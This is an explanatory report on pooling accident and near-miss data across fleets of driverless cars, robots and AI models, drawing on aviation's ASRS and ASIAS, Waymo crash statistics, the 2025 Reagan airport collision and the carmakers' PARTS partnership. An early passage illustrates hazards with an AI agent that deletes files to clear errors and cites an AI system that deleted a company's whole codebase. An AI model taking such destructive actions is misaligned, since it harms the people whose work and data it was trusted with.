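# Pooling incident and near-miss data from fleets of AI systems

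## What is pooled, and what pooling can show

Pooling incident data means combining several organisations' records of accidents and close calls so that each can learn from the others. American aviation has gathered confidential reports for this purpose since 1975. Operators of driverless cars, robots and deployed AI models now face the same task. An operator is a firm that runs a fleet, meaning many copies of one system in use at once, and it usually has records only of its own fleet. Because the copies share software, a flaw in one is generally a flaw in all, and a single failure can lead to a repair across the whole fleet. A competitor whose machines have the same flaw benefits from that repair only if the two firms exchange records.

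### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to an accident into stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when that flaw meets an outside environment. The result may be harm or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a driverless car's software may be slow to recognise a person stepping out from behind a parked van. This hazard exists even while the car is in its depot. The situation arises when the car drives down a street full of delivery vans at school closing time. If a child steps out, the operator records a near miss if the car stops half a metre short, or an injury if it stops half a metre too late.

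A warehouse robot can follow the same path. The safety scanner on its arm might have a blind spot near the floor, where a worker kneels to pick up a dropped box. The arm could hit the worker, or it could swing through the space just after the worker stands up. With an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, the hazard might be a tendency to delete files in order to clear an error. An engineer creates the situation by giving the agent access to the company's working code. If a permission check blocks the deletion, the firm has had a near miss. Without the check, it loses the code. Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes a general-purpose AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

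In the narrow sense, an incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or contributed to harm, but Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents. The literature review *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace* describes two competing definitions of "near miss", a traditional one that covers only events and a "proactive" one that also covers unsafe acts and conditions. Members of a pool have to agree on definitions before they start counting, because otherwise a firm that logs every unsafe condition will look far more dangerous than one that logs only narrow escapes.

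### What a record can hold

The simplest record is a count, such as fourteen collisions in a quarter. It discloses little, but it doesn't show what caused the collisions. A written account can help a reader find causes, but it also discloses more. One US federal crash report, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a driverless taxi waiting at a red light in an Atlanta left-turn lane when a passenger car hit it from behind. The report omits the street names and the day of the month but includes the time, 3:46 in the morning, and someone with access to local police records could perhaps find the crash. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read the accounts of 78 driverless crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Many of them involved serious mistakes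 by other drivers, which a count would not have shown.

A sensor log (video, laser scans, speeds, the path the software had planned) lets analysts measure what happened in an incident. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, uses its vehicles' sensor data to estimate how much each collision changed a vehicle's speed, and puts the change below one mile per hour in 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions it reports. The same log may show faces, number plates and a passenger's front door, and a rival could learn a lot from it about how the system perceives the road. For a chat model, the equivalent record is the transcript, which contains whatever the user typed.

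The kinds of data described so far become more sensitive as they become more useful. Reconstructed scenarios partly avoid this tradeoff. Engineers rebuild an event in simulation, without the faces of the people involved, and another operator can then run its own software through it. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A library of such scenarios still reveals which situations a developer finds hard. Finally, operators can use federated learning, in which they keep their raw records private and exchange only model updates, the changes that training on those records makes to a model's internal numbers. Engineers can't read an update for lessons as they can a crash report, and it can still carry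 traces of the data used in training.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The statistical argument for pooling is that it increases exposure, the amount of use over which events are counted, such as miles driven or tasks completed. Suppose vehicles encounter a hazard on average once every 50 million miles, and a fleet drives 10 million miles. The expected number of encounters is 0.2. If encounters are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Five such fleets together drive 50 million miles, which raises the expected number to 1 and the chance of at least one encounter to 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

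The chance that at least one operator meets the hazard is 63% with or without a pool, but pooling changes who learns of it. Without a pool, all five operators learn of the hazard only if each one meets it, and the chance of that is 0.18 to the fifth power, or about one in 5,000. With a pool, all five learn of it from a single encounter. Pooling also helps when a single case looks like a fluke and engineers need two before they suspect a pattern. One fleet has a 1.8% chance of collecting two or more cases over its 10 million miles. The five together have a 26% chance, and much of that comes from single cases at different firms, which nobody would connect without a pool.

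Even a record with no events gives an upper bound on the event rate. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without an event is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Ten million miles without an event put the upper bound at 0.3 events per million miles, and 50 million put it at 0.06.

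*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock's warning that even 10 million fleet miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That was right for deaths, but injuries are much more common. By the report's formula, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a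 fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the RAND figure, but the RAND figure assumes no deaths, and human drivers at the 2013 national rate would produce only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. For the wider class of crashes that cause serious injury or death, it reports 95% fewer than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

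The evidence is again more limited when the data are split by city. Waymo has recorded no crash of that class in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the clean record does not yet show that the cars are safer there. In Los Angeles, a clean record over 67.1 million miles gives a bound of 0.045, which is below the benchmark of 0.15, so it does show that the cars are safer. Pooling would be most useful to an operator with Atlanta's mileage and no data from other cities.

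### When a pool misleads

This arithmetic assumes that the miles are alike, and they seldom are. If five fleets together drive 50 million miles without an event, the upper bound of 0.06 events per million miles applies only to their average rate. Any one fleet, judged on its own 10 million miles, could have a rate five times as high. Roads also differ. The human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so two operators, one in each city, whose cars drove exactly as well as local people would have rates that differ by more than a factor of three. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2026) gives an overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was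 small.

Software changes too, sometimes within weeks. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and points out that studies of driver-assistance features often group several manufacturers for the same reason. Pooling is a fair way to measure how a technology has performed so far, but it doesn't show that the newest release, or the weakest member of a pool, performs as well.

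A worse mistake is to treat counts as rates. The IIHS researchers judged that 159 of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024 were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police: 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Zoox's lower count could reflect a safer car or just fewer miles. Outsiders can't tell which, because US rules require firms to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Estimating the mileage still leaves the crash rate uncertain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates Waymo's miles in four cities from published milestones, and the crash rate ranges from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles depending on the estimate. Without any mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash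 types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every firm that files reports, but they can't determine crash rates.

The denominator is even harder to find for AI models. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that reported AI incidents can rise because of greater risk per use, more use, or more press attention. They could divide driverless car incidents by the miles that California requires companies to report, but for deepfakes they had to use the number of "stars" that users had given the main open-source tools on the code-hosting site GitHub, a very indirect measure of how many deepfakes were made.

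### Do near misses predict accidents?

Near misses are attractive to pool because they are plentiful and because safety managers have long believed that they occur in a fixed ratio to injuries. The belief goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who used insurance data in the 1930s to estimate that there were 300 no-injury accidents and 29 minor injuries for every major one. The medical guideline *Quality indicators for ICU* remarks that people call this ratio a law when it was only an estimate. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accidents. The pyramid usually credited to him, in the version that *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* reproduces, has 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses and 10 minor injuries for each major injury. That is 30 near misses per major injury compared with Heinrich's 300, presumably in part because the two ratios use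 different definitions of a near miss.

Other data fit Heinrich's ratios no better. Wei and Heim repeat an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm, but they also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. That is between four and five harmless events for each harmful one, compared with Heinrich's ten. On the streets where Waymo operates, the human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every crash that seriously injures or kills. Waymo's cars have had roughly 180 injury crashes and 3 of the serious kind, a ratio of 60 to 1. That ratio is rough because it rests on only three serious crashes, and both ratios compare grades of harm, not near misses with harm. Still, the shape of the pyramid seems to depend on who or what is driving.

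Whether minor and serious events share causes is a separate question, and a more important one for a pool. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* assumes they do, and notes that British railways, German industry and Australian mines study their near misses to learn about errors and system deficiencies. The literature is divided. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* mentions both a statistical study meant to confirm Heinrich's theory for workplace accidents and critics who hold that accidents are mainly caused by poor management systems, not human actions. The answer probably varies with the mechanism. A car that brakes late for a child but stops in time has the same fault as one that does not stop. But a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, which for years counted as a reportable crash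 in the United States, reveals little about collisions at speed. Sorting near misses by mechanism and identifying what prevented the harm each time is more useful than multiplying their number by a constant.

### Design choices and recurring difficulties

Wei and Heim based their framework on the research literature and on nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They describe any reporting system along seven dimensions.

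| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
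| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

A reporting system's policy goal constrains most of its other design choices. A system for learning needs candid reports, but the prospect of a fine discourages candour. Wei and Heim therefore suggest building separate systems for learning and accountability, and find that few systems pursue both. Every design has to deal with privacy, data poisoning and incentives.

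Privacy is hard to protect because the details that make a record instructive also identify people and firms. De-identification, the removal of such details, works least well on the rare events that are most valuable to a pool, since an unusual crash is easy to recognise from its description. In a city with two or three driverless fleets, even a record without a company name could have come from only a few companies.

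Poisoning is contributing false or crafted data to corrupt what others learn from the pool. Pools of rare events are vulnerable to it. With one crash in 50 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 0.095 per million miles; with none, it is 0.06. A member can shift the bound from one value to the other by inventing or concealing a single crash.

Firms also have an incentive not to report failures. Reporting risks lawsuits, bad press and the loss of a technical lead, while most of the benefit goes to competitors. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls that the rail regulator had modelled on aviation's, and that some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. A legal duty to report helps only in the cases its wording covers. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules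 on reporting security breaches, and companies then didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

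## Aviation: confidential reports and shared flight data

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crew went down to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe, and the Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Virginia about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, traced the early descent to a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and to confusion over air traffic terminology.

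The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, at the same place on the same approach, six weeks earlier. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the United pilots had reported the ambiguous chart to a new anonymous programme at their company. United warned its other pilots, and the FAA heard about the problem. But the industry had no accepted way to get such a warning to every airline quickly.

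The FAA announced a national programme for confidential reports in the spring of 1975. NASA agreed in August to run it, and the programme began operating in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

### The path of a report

In April 2024 a pilot described to ASRS a landing at Reagan National, the airport closest to central Washington. As the plane followed the river towards the runway, its collision-alert system warned of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The report ended with a suggestion: "Need to have better separation for DCA traffic on the river visual". (DCA is the airport's code.)

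Anyone in aviation can file such a report, including controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators. Most reports come from pilots. In March 1996, for example, airline pilots sent 71% of the 2,568 reports and controllers sent 3%. The reports go to NASA rather than the FAA because the FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, and it concluded that people would write more freely to an agency without those powers. The FAA funds the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and handles the reports. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars them from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline.

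NASA's staff first screen each report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, leaving the reporter's name on both. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they remove identifying details and alert the FAA and others who need to know.

Every form has a strip that identifies the reporter, so analysts can contact them with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy. The reporter therefore has dated proof of filing, and NASA has no name to disclose. The analysts delete details that could identify anyone else in the report, merge accounts of the same event, and add the result to a public database.

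By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one alert for every 135 reports. Alerts from around that time concerned a failed autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747 and ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. An alert is only a notice, and the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer decides how to respond.

### What the safe harbour covers

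A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish people for what they report, within stated limits. The limits here appear in an official circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere. If a controller notices a plane at the wrong altitude, for example, the FAA can find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

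- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The finding of a violation stands even when the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot can in effect use the waiver only once in five years. The promise also binds only the FAA, so an employer or a court can still act on other evidence. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

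These terms encourage people to report honest mistakes while still letting the FAA punish recklessness. They work only if people trust NASA with their names. The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

### Flight data and the neutral steward

ASRS depends on somebody noticing an event and writing it down. Airlines have added Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report to the airline and a committee from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report. The airline cannot use an accepted report to discipline anyone, but the committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, substance abuse or deliberate falsehood. Airlines also routinely analyse the digital records of ordinary flights for events such as collision alerts, including events that no pilot reported.

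Each airline could still see only its own flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 20 US airlines were monitoring flight data in 2008 and 61 had programmes for staff reports, but until that year none had a robust way to compare itself with the industry. The FAA and the airlines had launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to provide one. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, is the programme's neutral data steward. It holds members' data, analyses it and returns only agreed results. An executive board of government and industry representatives decides which analyses MITRE may run.

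Suppose an airline wants to know whether its crews receive too many collision alerts. It sends its flight data to MITRE, which removes identifying details and counts alerts in every member's data by the same definition. MITRE then calculates a rate for the whole membership, which the airline sees next to its own on a secure website. If the airline's rate is 12 alerts per 10,000 flights and the membership's rate is 8, it has a reason to investigate. Each member still owns its data, and no other member can see its rate or access its data directly.

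By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and access to digital data from more than 32 million flights. American carmakers later adapted the model for driver-assistance systems, as NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains. However, comparing an airline with others shows only whether it is unusual, so it doesn't reveal a danger that all airlines share.

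### The evidence on deaths

NASA wrote in 1996 that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt", but didn't estimate how many. The best-known figure is an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits this to the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, together with new aircraft and regulations. The team is a government and industry group that selects safety measures, and it now uses ASIAS studies to do so. ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can't have contributed much to the fall. ASRS was already 22 years old in 1998, so the timing is no reason to credit it either.

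Much else had changed since 1974. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), published by ALPA, the main American pilots' union, credits the crash with leading to ASRS and also to mandatory ground-proximity warnings in airliners, standardised approach procedures and better training. An alarm that sounds when the ground is too close directly guards against accidents like TWA 514, whether or not anyone files a report.

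Comparing members with non-members might separate the effect of pooling from other causes, but hardly any airlines remain outside to form a control group. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2013, in *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress, but More Advanced*, that ASIAS already covered 95% of airline operations. The same review judged that using it to predict risks was still years away. Fatal airline crashes have also become too rare for year-to-year changes to be very informative. The evidence that pooling helps therefore consists mostly of cases in which someone reported a hazard and someone else fixed it. These cases make a benefit likely but don't show how large it is.

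The number of reports also can't show whether flying is becoming safer because, like counts of AI incidents, it can rise for reasons other than danger. The waiver rewards people for reporting their own violations, so the database probably overrepresents these relative to hazards that put nobody's licence at risk. Pilots also can't report an aircraft they never noticed. Coverage can be good when an event leaves physical traces. Wei and Heim, for example, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Near misses between aircraft leave none, and radar records from Washington show how many of them go unreported.

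### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac, and the jet was landing on runway 33, whose approach path crosses that route. Even a helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's 200-foot ceiling would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path. The last safeguard was the helicopter crew's ability to see the jet. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told the Senate that the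 crew had twice said they had it in sight.

After the crash, ASIAS analysts searched radar data for 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 events in which a commercial plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. FlightGlobal and others reported that figure in March 2025, but it is a poor measure of danger. The radar data do not show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was keeping clear of it, which is a permitted and common way to separate traffic. Of these events, 85 were more worrying because the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Events this close happened more than twice a month on average, or about once in every 11,000 flights.

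Other records held warnings too, as the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) documents in detail. The table lists what each held about encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport. (The 85 pilot reports are unrelated to the 85 radar events.)

| Records | Encounters | Period | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | 85 close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | The airline concerned, ASIAS |
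| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls | January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| ASRS | 33 close calls | 1988 to 2024 | Everyone |
| Airlines' flight data | 78 cockpit commands to climb or descend | 2021 to 2024 | The airline concerned, ASIAS |
| FAA radar archive | 348 passes within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
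| Army near-miss reports | None | October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

Over 36 years, people sent ASRS 33 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport, while the radar archive recorded 348 passes within 500 feet in about seven years on just two helicopter routes. The two sources use different definitions, but the gap is too large for the reports to have shown how often the aircraft came close.

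### Why nobody acted

Some of the data had a gap where the collision happened. The collision-alert system on airliners gives a general warning of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, a command to climb or descend. During descent, it suppresses the commands below 900 feet, where they would often be false alarms. ASIAS analysts had noticed a risk from helicopters near two bridges farther out, but closer to the runway there were no commands to count. About half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record the general warnings in the data their airlines monitored.

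From February 2020 to February 2025, flights near Reagan National received 13.9 climb-or-descend commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. An airline that used this rate to decide which airports needed attention would have focused on other airports.

The radar data did not have this blind spot, but the FAA used its radar archive mainly to study efficiency, and ASIAS did not actively monitor the proximity data available to it. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close". Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first counts after the crash conflicted with later ones.

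An automatic FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport for human review between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers had judged subjectively and had looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. That was a poor test, because a helicopter there could follow the rules and still pass 75 feet below a jet.

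The operators, who could have changed how they flew, knew even less. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the data arrived three to six months late and did not include the radar measurements. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data. Defence policy required one, but an Army official testified that the Pentagon had declined to fund it. On the stretch of route where the collision happened, 49% of helicopter flights in the 13 months to January 2025 went above the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures after it found out, which suggests that telling operators could have prevented some of the encounters.

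After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, controllers in the airport's tower proposed moving or abolishing that part of the route. Members of their working group recalled that senior managers did not explain why the route stayed. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved hotspots for movements on the ground. Some air traffic staff told the investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, despite a promise not to punish people who reported them.

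Similar failures had happened before. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) covered the inspector general's finding that the FAA was collecting controllers' reports but not using them effectively to improve safety. In 1974, the FAA also knew about the United crew's escape before the TWA crash. ASRS and ASIAS made it much easier to collect and share warnings, but neither program has the authority to move a helicopter route.

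The final findings of the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* put the FAA's decisions first among the causes: it placed the route too close to a runway approach, did not regularly review routes and available data, and did not act on recommendations. The other causes were the system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the tower team's workload, and the Army's handling of altimeter errors. The board listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. That ranking seems right, because better sharing would have given more people grounds to object to the route, but the FAA could have closed it with the information it already had. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts six weeks after the collision.

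The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asked the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data. By September 2026 the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*.

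### Conditions that AI fleets lack

The safe harbour works because pilots have licences and fear losing them. The engineers and remote staff who see a driverless car's failures generally hold no licence that a safety regulator could suspend. The same is true of people who work on AI models, so the FAA's waiver would offer both groups almost nothing. Their main worry is more likely to be their employer's reaction.

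Airlines also share a physical system. Every airline flying into Dulles in 1974 used the same approach past a mountain, so one crew's warning was useful to all of them. Two robotaxi firms may use the same street, but if one firm's software fails to recognise a cyclist, the other's may not have that flaw. A warning about the street itself, such as one about a confusing junction, would transfer better. AI models share less of their environment, though developers who build on the same software tools can inherit the same faults.

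Air traffic control also gives aviation an outside record of nearly every flight. Without radar, investigators could not have known how many encounters the reports had missed. No such record exists for a warehouse robot or a chatbot, so a pool would usually have to rely on the operators' own logs. Knowledge of AI failures is also more scattered. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a particular group of aviation workers, whereas Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents to be spread among many parties along the supply chain.

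Pooled averages also protect confidentiality better when there are more members. An average across 45 airlines discloses very little about any one of them, but if two equally large robotaxi firms pooled their data, each could work out the other's rate exactly from the average and its own rate.

Cars, robots and models can log their own behaviour automatically, so AI fleets can copy aviation's flight-data monitoring more easily than its confidential reporting. But the operator then decides whether to release the logs, so a safe harbour would have to protect the firm. A safety regulator cannot remove many of the risks that deter firms from reporting, such as lawsuits.

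## Carmakers pool data through a neutral third party

Carmakers, like airlines, could learn more from their safety records by combining them. But a rival could exploit the data, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, could use it to order recalls. In 2018 NHTSA and a group of carmakers formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which neither competitors nor the regulator can see a firm's raw data. MITRE is the data steward, as it already was for airlines in ASIAS.

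PARTS studies driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking, which help a person who is still driving. Six carmakers supplied data for the pilot, according to ExecutiveBiz. NHTSA's *PARTS* now lists 13 carmakers, which together sell about 90% of new vehicles in the United States.

### How MITRE links cars to crashes

Suppose a carmaker builds a small SUV with automatic braking in 2021. It sends MITRE the vehicle identification number, the list of assistance features, the build and sale dates, and whether the buyer was a private customer or a fleet. In 2023 the SUV rear-ends another car in Ohio. The police report includes the identification number, the point of impact, the weather and any injuries. NHTSA collects such reports from the states and passes them to MITRE.

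States describe crashes differently. Some give the point of impact as a position on a clock face, with 12 at the front, while others use phrases such as "right rear bumper". MITRE converts the police reports to one format and the carmakers' feature lists to another, then matches them by identification number. The police report does not say whether the SUV had automatic braking, and the carmaker may not know about the crash, so only the combined record can show how cars with the feature perform.

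All members receive the aggregate results. Each carmaker also receives a private benchmark that compares its own vehicles with the aggregate results. The government gets only the aggregate results, never a carmaker's data or benchmark, according to MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2025).

To keep results anonymous, PARTS requires every vehicle category in a study to include models from at least three carmakers. Minivans just meet this minimum, with one model each from Honda, Stellantis and Toyota. If a category had only two carmakers, each could subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's. Adding a third means that subtraction gives only the combined figures of two competitors, although two members could still work out the third's figures by sharing their own. Members also have to trust MITRE with their raw records, which the cryptographic methods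 used in federated learning try to make unnecessary.

### Who decides what to study

The carmakers and NHTSA each have one vote on the board that governs PARTS. The board acts only when everyone agrees, so any one of them can block a decision. NHTSA co-chairs the board but has no special authority. The Department of Transportation pays all the costs, so members contribute only data and staff time, and they can leave whenever they like.

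These terms make it easy to join, but they also limit what PARTS can ask. It publishes no results by brand, so car buyers can't use it to find out which brand's brakes work best. The 13 carmakers probably wouldn't agree to a ranking, since one of them would come last. A carmaker can learn from its private benchmark that its system is weak, but it decides for itself what to do about it.

Member carmakers also influence the analysis, which is a conflict of interest because they are helping to judge their own products. They agreed on which crashes count as relevant to each feature, and for a 2026 study their working group used "expert opinion" to choose which statistically significant results to highlight. PARTS reduces this conflict by publishing its methods and taking advice from specialists at the University of Michigan.

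A bill that Senators Peters and Young introduced in April 2025 would give PARTS a firmer legal basis. According to LegisTrack's *Vehicle Safety Research Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would authorise $4 million for PARTS in 2026, rising to $9 million in 2030. Members would keep ownership of their data, the public could not obtain the data through freedom-of-information requests, and nobody could lawfully reverse-engineer the results. The bill was still in committee in early 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. NHTSA still calls PARTS a prototype and says its funding model may change.

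### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest test of this arrangement so far is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025). Nine carmakers supplied data on 98 million vehicles. The crash data covered 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. MITRE matched 7.7 million vehicles across the two datasets, and 2.1 million of those were in the kinds of crash the study examined.

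Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. Braking systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 9%.

PARTS had no mileage for most of the 98 million vehicles, so it could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it estimated exposure from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. A car's automatic brakes do little to prevent these crashes, so their number should mainly reflect how much people drive the car. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

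A smaller follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), gives counts that make the arithmetic easy to follow:

| Cars | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 6,104 | 25,925 | 0.235 |
| Without automatic braking | 5,213 | 10,502 | 0.496 |

Dividing 0.235 by 0.496 gives an odds ratio of about 0.47, which means 53% fewer crashes for cars with automatic braking. After adjusting for state, model year, calendar year and fleet ownership, PARTS estimated a 48% reduction.

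### How far to trust the comparison

The method would exaggerate the benefit if cars with automatic braking were hit from behind more often, which could happen if they stop without warning. The follow-up study could check this because each of the nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for one small SUV model and one pickup model, 8.6 million vehicles in all. Per mile, cars with automatic braking were hit from behind about 6% less often (95% confidence interval 1% to 10%), so if anything the method slightly understates the benefit.

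The study also estimated the main effect directly from mileage and found a 50% reduction, close to the 48% from the other method. This is good evidence that crashes from behind are a fair measure of exposure. But both estimates use the same 11,317 front-end crashes and would share most other biases, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the whole result.

One such bias could arise if cautious people are more likely to buy cars with automatic braking. They would run into fewer vehicles even without it, but other drivers would still hit them just as often, so the method would attribute the effect of their caution to the brakes. The January study adjusted for age, gender, alcohol or drugs, and distraction, which probably removes some but not all of this bias.

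The effect of automatic emergency braking is also harder to measure in recent models. More than 90% of cars had it by model year 2023, according to MITRE's *PARTS*, so there are few similar cars without it to compare them with. New cars tend to crash less for other reasons too. PARTS therefore subtracts a correction from its estimates for model years 2020 and later. The improvement from 46% to 52% depends partly on that correction, and is less certain than the overall finding that automatic braking prevents about half of these crashes.

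Carmakers' records show whether a car left the factory with a feature, but not whether the feature was on when the car crashed. If some drivers switch automatic braking off, its effect when on is larger than the estimated 49%. Police reports can bias the result the other way because they often miss minor crashes. If automatic braking turns a serious collision into a bump that nobody reports, the study counts the crash as prevented.

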